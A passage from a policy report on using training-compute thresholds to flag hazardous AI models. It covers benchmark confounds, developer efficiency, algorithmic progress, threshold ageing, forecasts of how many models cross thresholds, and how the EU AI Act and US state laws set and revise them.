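Testers could also check whether compute causes a particular hazard by running every size of a model family on the same cyber range. Hackenburg and colleagues came close to this in their persuasion study, where they post-trained open models identically.

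### Giving old and new models the same preparation

Newer models usually outperform older ones with the same training compute, and researchers need to find out why. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) suspected that developers had begun preparing their models for the kinds of tasks in popular benchmarks. A developer can do this without cheating, for example by training a model to answer multiple-choice questions without showing it any from the test.

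Researchers tested 56 base models, which are pre-trained but not yet trained as assistants. The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters and were trained with about 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ FLOP. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than earlier ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

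Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups fell to about half a point on each test, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra training also took very little compute. Three passes over the 200 million tokens of mathematics would add only 0.03% to the 2 trillion tokens on which Llama 2 7B had already been trained.

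Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they prepared only some copies of the older models, and these beat the unprepared copies by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. The second showed that the newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily knowing more. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points when the questions listed the answers as options A to D, but had no significant lead when testers measured which answer a model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

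Task preparation mediates the effect of a model's training date on its score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that preparation accounts for 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, while everything else that changed with date, apart from compute, accounts for −0.4 and 0.0 points. The 0.0 estimate for GSM8K has a standard error of 3.2 points, so newer models could still have a real advantage of several points in mathematics. The analysis assumes that preparing a model after pre-training has the same effect as including the material in pre-training, and that the models were prepared enough that more preparation would make no difference.

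The result was weaker on some harder benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models | Lead after the same preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | About 0 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | About 0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 points | About 0 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 1.5 points | 0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

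Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the preparation suited MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 less well. For instance, MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. Or the newer models may really have been better at these tasks.

The experiment also supports using compute as an indicator. After 64,000 practice examples, log compute explained 95% of the variation in the older models' MMLU scores, up from 63%, and the models began to score above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10²². Some sudden jumps in ability may therefore reflect how much preparation a model needs before it can show what it has learned.

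All 56 models were trained with less than a tenth of the compute set by the EU threshold, and none was a reasoning model, so the result may not hold for the 2026 frontier. But testers could repeat the experiment for hacking by giving old and new open-weight models the same practice exercises before testing them on a cyber range. If the newer models' lead disappeared, an attacker could get much the same help from a cheaply prepared older model, and a rule based on release date would not cover that model.

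### Differences between developers

A developer's methods can affect hazard at any given level of compute. Mertens and colleagues included a separate term in their regression for each of ten major developers, and for small, medium and large groups of other developers. They converted each term into a multiple of compute:

multiple = 10^(developer effect / effect of ten times the compute)

Microsoft's effect was 1.407 in log-odds, and a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to 0.789. Microsoft's models therefore performed as though they had about 10^(1.407/0.789) ≈ 60 times the compute of small developers' models. The multiple for DeepSeek was 2.3.

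Efficiency also varied a lot among models from the same developer. After adjusting for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. If that held at larger scales, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 4.1 × 10²⁵, and the EU threshold would cover only the second.

These differences don't necessarily come from skill. The least compute any major developer used to train a model that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold during the study. The last model in that series, at 10^21.4 FLOP, is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model and using distillation. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 10^21.4 FLOP is only enough to train on about 100 billion tokens, so the figure evidently leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which accounts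 for some of the apparent efficiency.

The developer terms also miss differences between one developer's models. If a company saves its best data for its largest models, the regression attributes the effect of that data to compute. Comparing models within a family avoids this problem if every size was trained on the same data.

### Whether better algorithms depend on scale

The estimates so far assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models themselves. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

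Researchers took a small transformer, the design behind current language models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings from several improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing LSTMs, an older design, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

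The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to the largest models of 2017, it was about 77-fold. This happens whenever the loss of one design falls more steeply with compute. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−α′) for the new one,

saving ∝ C^(1 − α/α′)

where C is the compute of the old design. If α/α′ were 0.8, the saving would grow by a factor of 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5 for every hundredfold increase in compute.

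Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain by 2023. Measured on a log scale, 88% of it came from two changes that help more as training is scaled up: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a better division of compute between parameters and data. These totals are extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and developers' practices before the changes are partly unknown. The controlled comparisons are still good evidence that some algorithms save more compute at larger scales.

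When an algorithm's value depends on scale, it is harder to attribute progress to either compute or time. Compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so such an algorithm would seem to improve every year even if nobody changed it. A compute cap would also have a larger effect than we would expect from k alone, because it would both remove the direct benefit of extra compute and keep models at a scale where some new algorithms help less.

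Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress in small models has been much slower than most people assumed, but Mertens and colleagues found that small models had improved the most. The studies cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested design changes by their effect on loss, while Mertens and colleagues used benchmark scores, which also reflect better data, distillation and task preparation. The finding by Mertens and colleagues is probably more relevant to hazard, since someone who misuses a small model benefits from all of these improvements.

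### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for an outcome such as survival. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs reduced deaths. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

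The irregular beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, and the harm outweighed any benefit. No amount of data on untreated patients would have revealed this harm.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for using a surrogate to judge a treatment:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the true outcome.
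- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

The last condition is a screening-off test, and the CAST drugs failed it. When the treatment is a compute cap, the surrogate is training compute and the outcome is hazard. The condition requires that a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁵ be no more hazardous than one trained with the same compute without a cap. This seems unlikely, because a developer who has reached the cap has a strong reason to put more effort into reasoning training, distillation and better data, all of which can add capability using little compute.

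A surrogate may also be valid for one treatment but not another. A cap on each model's training compute leaves a developer free to use its remaining chips for experiments and teacher models, while a limit on how many chips the developer can buy restricts those uses too. Even if both rules reduced the final model's training compute by the same amount, the limit on chips would probably reduce hazard more.

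### Goodhart's law

The surrogate in CAST failed even though nobody tried to manipulate it. Regulators must also deal with developers responding to their rules. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

Suppose 16 of the 20 models above a compute threshold are hazardous, as are 5 of the 100 below it. The threshold covers 16 of the 21 hazardous models, or 76%. After it becomes law, the developers of 8 hazardous models cut pre-training and add enough reasoning training to keep the same abilities. Now 8 of the 12 models above the threshold are hazardous, as are 13 of the 108 below it. The threshold covers only 38% of the hazardous models, although the models are just as dangerous as before.

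Something similar has already happened with benchmark scores. As developers came to want high scores on MMLU, their models got more practice at that kind of test, and the scores were no longer a fair way to compare old and new models.

An indicator is more useful if it is a cause of risk, because a developer that changes it to avoid a rule may also reduce the risk. For example, a developer that cuts compute to avoid a rule partly serves the rule's purpose, unless it offsets the cut by improving something else. Bringing a release date forward to avoid a rule does not reduce the hazard.

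Regulators can watch for this by testing a random sample of below-threshold models each year. In the example, the share of those models that were hazardous rose from 5% to 12%. A sample of 30 models would be too small to detect that change reliably, so the regulator would have to test most of the models or combine several years of results.

### What each design can establish

A regression is enough for selecting models to test, as long as the regulator keeps checking it against new models. Justifying a cap on compute requires evidence that compute causes capability, that capability causes the hazard, and that developers can't easily make up for the lost compute. The most direct evidence would come from randomly applying a rule to some developers and not others, but there are too few frontier developers for such a trial.

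| Design | What it holds fixed | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on compute and date | Only the variables included | How well the indicators predict hazard while developers' habits stay the same | Whether changing an indicator would change hazard |
| Screening-off test | Capability | Whether compute affects hazard other than through capability, if the measurements are precise | Whether compute causes capability |
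| Model family | Developer, algorithms and type of data | The effect of compute on capability under one set of methods | Effects under other methods, and on hazard unless testers measure it |
| Same preparation for all models | Practice at the task | How much of the newer models' lead comes from practice | What causes any lead that remains |
| Separate term for each developer | Lasting differences between developers | How much performance differs between developers at equal compute | Whether skill, data or uncounted compute is responsible |
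| Changing one part of training | The rest of the training method | What that part contributes at the tested scale | Its contribution in much larger models |
| Randomised trial of a rule | Other influences, on average | Whether the rule reduces hazard | Whether a different rule would work, or developers would adapt later |

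## Choosing the threshold value

After choosing an indicator, a regulator must set a threshold. Reviewers then examine only the models above it. A false alarm is a harmless model above the threshold, and a miss is a hazardous model below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the best value depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

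Suppose 10 of 200 models are hazardous, and a threshold flags 40 models, including 9 of the 10. Two ratios describe how well it works:

sensitivity = hazardous models flagged / all hazardous models = 9 / 10 = 90%

precision = hazardous models flagged / all models flagged = 9 / 40 = 22.5%

Even at a precision of 22.5%, a flagged model is 4.5 times as likely to be hazardous as one picked at random, and reviewers have 160 fewer models to examine. Precision falls when hazardous models are rarer. If only 2 of the 200 were hazardous, and the threshold still caught 90% of hazardous models and flagged 16% of harmless ones, precision would be about 5%.

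The table compares this threshold with a higher and a lower one. The last two columns give the total harm from both kinds of error, measured in needless reviews.

| Threshold | Flagged | Hazardous models caught | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss equals 20 reviews | Cost if a miss equals 60 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 89 | 249 |
| Middle | 40 | 9 | 31 | 1 | 51 | 91 |
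| Low | 81 | 10 | 71 | 0 | 71 | 71 |

The low threshold catches the tenth hazardous model but adds 40 false alarms. It is the better choice only if missing a hazardous model is worse than 40 needless reviews. In general, if a miss is k times as bad as a needless review, a group of models is worth reviewing when more than 1 / (k + 1) of them are hazardous. For k = 40, that is 1 in 41, or about 2.4%.

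Suppose a review costs $1 million and an unreviewed hazardous model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage (both invented figures). The 40 extra reviews cost $40 million, and the expected damage from the model is $100 million. The lower threshold therefore pays for itself if reviewing the model prevents at least 40% of the expected damage.

This calculation assumes that more reviews won't mean worse reviews, which is doubtful because there are few qualified reviewers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. They warn that requiring too many audits encourages auditors to do them quickly and badly. If reviewers recognise 95% of the hazardous models they examine under the middle threshold, but only 80% under the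 low one because they are rushed, they find 9 × 0.95 ≈ 8.6 hazardous models under the middle threshold and 10 × 0.80 = 8 under the low one.

A cheap screening test can avoid much of this problem. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend a tiered approach, with costly safety evaluations only for models that reach a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. Suppose the regulator uses the low threshold and gives all 81 models a test that costs a twentieth as much as a full review, flags 95% of the hazardous models and clears three-quarters of the harmless ones. About 27 models then get a full review. The total cost equals about 31 full reviews, compared with 40 at the middle threshold, and reviewers see 9.5 hazardous models on average instead of 9.

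### Above, at or below the frontier

Regulators don't have a list of hazardous models, so they have set compute thresholds relative to the largest models of the day. Heim and Koessler describe three options, using 2024 values. A threshold above the frontier (10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP) covers only models larger than any yet released, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. A threshold at the frontier (10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP) also covers the leading existing models, so governments can check developers' claims about them. A threshold below the frontier (10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP) gives a wide safety margin but covers many models that will prove harmless. The 2023 US executive order set its threshold above the frontier, and the EU's AI Act set its threshold at the frontier.

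Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold should reflect what a model can do after post-training and with its usual tools, since that is the form in which people use it. They suggest that regulators could lower the threshold by about another factor of ten, in case developers later find better ways to enhance the same model. Lowering it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would roughly triple the number of models covered at the end of 2026, from 24 to 77, according to one forecast.

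### How a fixed compute threshold ages

If the compute needed for a given capability falls g-fold a year, a capability that first took C₀ takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

after t years. For a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP, the requirement after two years is 1.1 × 10²⁴ at g = 3 and 2.8 × 10²³ at g = 6, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated from model families. Other estimates differ widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range from 3 to 60, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives 1.8 to 5.3.

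| Annual fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 months |

To keep the threshold low enough to cover this capability until the next review, a regulator has to set it lower at the start by a factor of g^T, where T is the number of years between reviews. At g = 6, this margin is 36-fold for reviews every two years and 2.4-fold for reviews every six months. Heim and Koessler recommend checking the value at least every couple of months. This would reduce the margin to about 1.35-fold, but with little benefit, because the two usual ways of estimating compute already differ by a factor of 1.4.

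The rate g is an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall. Heim and Koessler point out that society may become better at managing the same capability, for example if defenders use AI to repair software. If the effective compute an attacker needed to do the same damage doubled each year, the threshold would need to fall threefold a year instead of sixfold. More malicious actors would have the opposite effect.

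Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10²⁵ FLOP, though they don't change what that much computation can produce. Epoch AI expects computation per dollar to grow about 1.3-fold a year. A capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, or about $7 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, would then cost about $460,000 two years later at g = 3 and $115,000 at g = 6. Lowering the threshold to keep covering equally hazardous models would then bring start-ups and universities under rules written for large companies. Raising it would spare them, but Heim and Koessler note that regulators would be accepting more risk.

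Eventually, no compute threshold works. Barnett, who studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development, describes the extreme case, in which someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. A rough calculation suggests how far off that might be. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, which is 1/800 of 10²⁵ FLOP. If g stays at 3, a year-long training run on that chip could match a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP after about six years. If g stays at 6, it could do so after less than four. This assumes that efficiency gains carry over fully to very small training runs, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of them don't.

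### How many models pass a fixed threshold

While hazardous models drop below a fixed threshold, other models exceed it as compute budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will do so. It projects total AI compute, growing about fourfold a year, and assumes that 30–40% of it will train models for release. It then divides this training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

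The table gives their median forecasts with 90% intervals. The middle columns count all models released by the end of the year, and the last column counts only that year's new models.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
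| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's projections rise faster. It expected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment levelled off and 528 in a boom. Both forecasts cover only notable models, meaning those with many citations or users, high training costs, record performance or historical importance. This restriction matters little near the frontier, but it excludes many models at lower thresholds. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 were notable.

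The forecasts agree fairly well with the available counts. Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's data showed 24. A later Epoch AI list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models, close to the midpoint between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. This is a weak test, because both forecasts were extrapolated from Epoch AI's data and the list stops before the years of fastest growth. Kumar and Manning also report that their 90% intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had used those years to build the forecast.

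Nobody can count the models above a threshold exactly, either. Epoch AI names another 22 models that are probably below 10²⁵ but could be above it. When developers don't disclose enough, it estimates compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. In a check of this method, the estimate for Qwen2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. A regulator relying on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold. Sources also disagree about whether GPT-4.5 passed 10²⁶. The list has it at 6.4 × 10²⁵, but Hackenburg and colleagues and Mertens and colleagues both put it above 10²⁶.

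The growth in numbers is a practical problem for the EU. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code write that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They worry that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may soon cover far more than the most advanced models, and they want the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. If each review took 2.5 person-years, an invented figure, reviewing the 48 new models that Kumar and Manning expect above the threshold in 2028 would take 120 person-years. Reviewing only the 15 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run would take about 38 person-years.

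But a longer list of covered models doesn't necessarily contain a larger share of false alarms. If 10²⁵ FLOP was enough to produce a dangerous model in 2024, the same amount should produce a more dangerous one in 2028, and most of the 165 models could deserve a review. Raising the threshold to reduce the workload would then exempt hazardous models. Evidence that models near 10²⁵ FLOP are harmless would be a better reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler think such evidence may well appear, because regulators chose the first thresholds as a precaution, when they knew little about what the models could do.

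### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A moving threshold keeps the number of covered models steadier than a fixed one does. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could find the largest existing model at the start of each quarter. For the next three months, the rules would cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute.

A rough formula shows why the forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year:

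number of models ≈ share of compute near the frontier / (largest model's share × average relative size)

A model is near the frontier if its training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest model's. About 90% of all training compute goes to such models, and Kumar and Manning's median assumption is that the largest model alone takes about 16%. If the models are spread evenly on a log scale, the average model in this range uses 0.39 times as much compute as the largest. This gives 0.9 / (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14 models near the frontier. Total compute is not in the formula, so this number stays the same however fast budgets grow.

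The result depends heavily on how concentrated training is. The formula gives 46 models if the largest share is 5%, and about 5 if it is 50%. Epoch AI's scenarios for the same group of models in 2030 range from 3 to 56.

One unusually large training run can also raise the threshold sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the largest model before February 2025, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that Grok-3, which xAI released that month, was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶. The threshold would have jumped from 5 × 10²⁴ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of the next quarter. A new model trained with as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would no longer have been covered, even though such models were no safer than before. Using the third-largest model as the reference would reduce this problem. The largest training runs take about 100 days, so the threshold could also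 change during a run. The regulator should therefore apply the value in force when training begins.

The alternative is to define the frontier by capability. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier" for general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. In September 2026, the Forum's definition would have set the threshold at about 150 on Epoch AI's capability index, the score of the year-old GPT-5. The top score that month was 166, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, would have just passed the threshold, and the smaller Gemma 4 31B, at 142, would not.

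A compute window of a factor of ten corresponds to a capability lag of slightly under a year. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's median projection assumes, and better methods reduce the compute needed g-fold, then

lag = ln 10 / ln(4.6 × g)

This comes to about 10 months at g = 3 and 8 months at g = 6, so the two rules would cover many of the same models. They would differ mainly on models that are unusually capable or weak for their training compute. For example, only the capability rule would cover a small model distilled from a frontier one.

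The effect of any rule based on a one-year lag depends on the pace of progress. Brundage and colleagues note that slower growth in capability scores would leave very few systems in scope, and faster growth would bring in many more. The best score rose by 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra. If progress slowed to 4 points a year, a one-year lag would correspond to only 4 points, less than the 6.4-point uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score. If progress stopped, a new model as dangerous as the best existing one wouldn't count as frontier under the industry definition, because it wouldn't outperform that model.

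### When hazards reach the frontier and then get cheap

Moving thresholds stabilise the workload, but they don't keep the covered level of hazard constant. The table compares them with fixed ones.

| Rule | While frontier models are harmless | When the whole frontier is hazardous | When the same hazard becomes cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute | More false alarms each year | Covers the frontier, with a growing workload | Misses efficient models below the line |
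| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | About 15 false alarms a year | Covers the largest models but exempts smaller hazardous ones | Misses nearly all the cheap models |
| Within a year of the best capability | False alarms vary with the pace of progress | Covers hazardous models of any size that are less than a year behind | Misses them once the frontier is more than a year ahead |
| Fixed capability level | Few false alarms if the level is right | Covers the frontier, with a growing workload | Covers the cheap models that testers manage to find |

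Suppose a hazardous ability first appears in the largest model of its time, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the threshold is set at a tenth of the largest run. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the threshold rises from 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. Over the same period, if g = 3, the compute needed for the ability falls to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could then train a hazardous model with 19 times the compute needed and still be exempt. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still cover every model with the ability, but only for about another month.

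A one-year capability window is long enough to cover the first open-weight models with a new hacking ability, since Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model is 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in that field. It would not cover a small company that reached the same ability after 18 months, even if defences had not improved.

The sensible solution is to use both kinds of rule. A threshold near the frontier selects models whose abilities nobody has seen before. Once testers confirm a hazard, the regulator adds a fixed threshold at the capability level where it appeared, and removes it only when defences can handle the hazard. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest several thresholds, each sufficient to bring a system into scope, with separate ones for specific dangers such as biology. They also suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could quickly exempt harmless models,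 which would reduce the burden of the extra false alarms.

### Setting, testing and revising the number

The procedure below uses compute as the example, but most of it applies to any indicator.

1. Estimate the errors at several candidate values. This takes hazard test results for models of many sizes, with safeguards off and the best available tools, and compute figures from their developers. If testers examine only the largest models, they can't tell how many hazardous ones a lower threshold would catch.

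2. Put a cost on each error. The regulator needs the price of a review, the number of good reviews its staff can do in a year, and a range for the damage a missed model might cause. The damage estimate will be very uncertain, so it helps to work backwards. If the middle threshold in the example beats the low one only when a miss costs fewer than 40 reviews, officials can discuss whether they believe that.

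3. Allow for ageing and measurement error. Suppose the cost comparison points to 10²⁵, the next review is six months away, g is 6 and compute figures are typically off by a factor of 1.4. The starting value is then 10²⁵ / (√6 × 1.4) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴. Estimates of g from benchmark scores already include better post-training, so a full tenfold margin for later enhancements would partly count the same thing twice. The regulator should check that it can handle the extra models at the lower value.

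4. Test the value on newer models. These must be models that played no part in choosing it, with the same measurements as before. The uncertainty will be large: a threshold that catches 9 of 10 hazardous models could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 56% to nearly 100% (the 95% interval).

5. Look for misses below the threshold. In the first example, 160 models fell below it and one was hazardous. A random sample of 30 would have only a 19% chance of including that model. If the sample contained no hazardous models, there could still be as many as 13 among the 160. Testers will find more misses if they concentrate on models just below the line and on small models with surprisingly high capability scores, but they need some random picks to estimate the total.

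6. Revise on fixed dates, and sooner after a surprise. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews of the compute threshold with continuing advice from experts. Each review needs new estimates of g, a count of models above the line, results from the sample below it, and evidence on whether defences have improved.

Raising the threshold takes far more evidence than lowering it. A single hazardous model just below the threshold may be enough to justify a lower value. But if missing one hazardous model is as bad as 40 needless reviews, exempting a group of models makes sense only if fewer than 2.4% of them are hazardous. Testers would need about 120 harmless results in a row to show this with 95% confidence from that group alone, and there may not be 120 such models. Fewer would be enough if much more capable models have also proved harmless in the same tests, since weaker models are unlikely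 to be more hazardous than stronger ones.

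## Using the threshold in laws and company policies

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶. Developers whose models exceed these thresholds face quite different duties, and only the EU can also apply its rules to an individual model below its threshold.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What it measures | Main duties above the line | How a developer can contest it | Who can change the figure |
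|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision about one model | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶; revenue above $500 million for the stricter duties | Publish a report at release and report incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | No rebuttal | The legislature |
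| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | No rebuttal | The legislature |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training compute above 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | No rebuttal | The Secretary of Commerce |

Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, both match California's definition.

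President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The later laws have no equivalent to its lower threshold for biological models. ESM3, the biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, was above that threshold but is below both 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

New York's law originally went further than California's. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models with similar capabilities that cost more than $5 million, including distilled models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed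 broad duties "without adequate specificity".

The amendments of March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation clause, and changed the definition of a large developer. The original definition was based on whether a company had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended definition is based on revenue. A start-up that had spent $150 million on training but had no customers would no longer count as a large developer.

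### Presumption, rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU AI Act places its strictest model duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" and treats training compute only as evidence of those capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the notification may be due before training ends.

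The developer can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification. Under *Article 52* (European Commission), it must give substantiated arguments that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risks. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that these arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the model stays in the strict category if the evidence is inconclusive.

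The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. The other criteria are benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. According to the European Commission, autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision if it has new reasons.

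The EU addresses most of the technical objections to compute through designation. The Commission can designate a small distilled model, or one with a short but very effective stage of reasoning training, so that it still comes under the strict duties. But someone has to notice the model first, and the Commission doesn't appear to have designated any by late November 2026.

A lower threshold helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10²³ FLOP for models that generate text, speech, images or video. The figure was 10²² in the consultation draft, but the Commission raised it because the small models it had used as examples came from universities and non-profits. The threshold is only an indication. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is exempt because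 it does one narrow job, and an unusually versatile model below 10²³ can be covered.

The guidelines call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable criterion for now. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation of the Act, but that interpretation doesn't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

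### Changing the number

The Commission must change the 10²⁵ figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this by delegated act, which is much faster than passing a new law. The Commission adopts the act alone, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, which they can extend to six.

The Commission had apparently not used this power by late November 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026) but left the Article 51 threshold at 10²⁵. The latest guidelines on who is covered date from 18 July 2025. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that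 the Commission had not committed to one. The scientific panel discussed evaluations and the main types of risk when it met in November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which does not mention the threshold.

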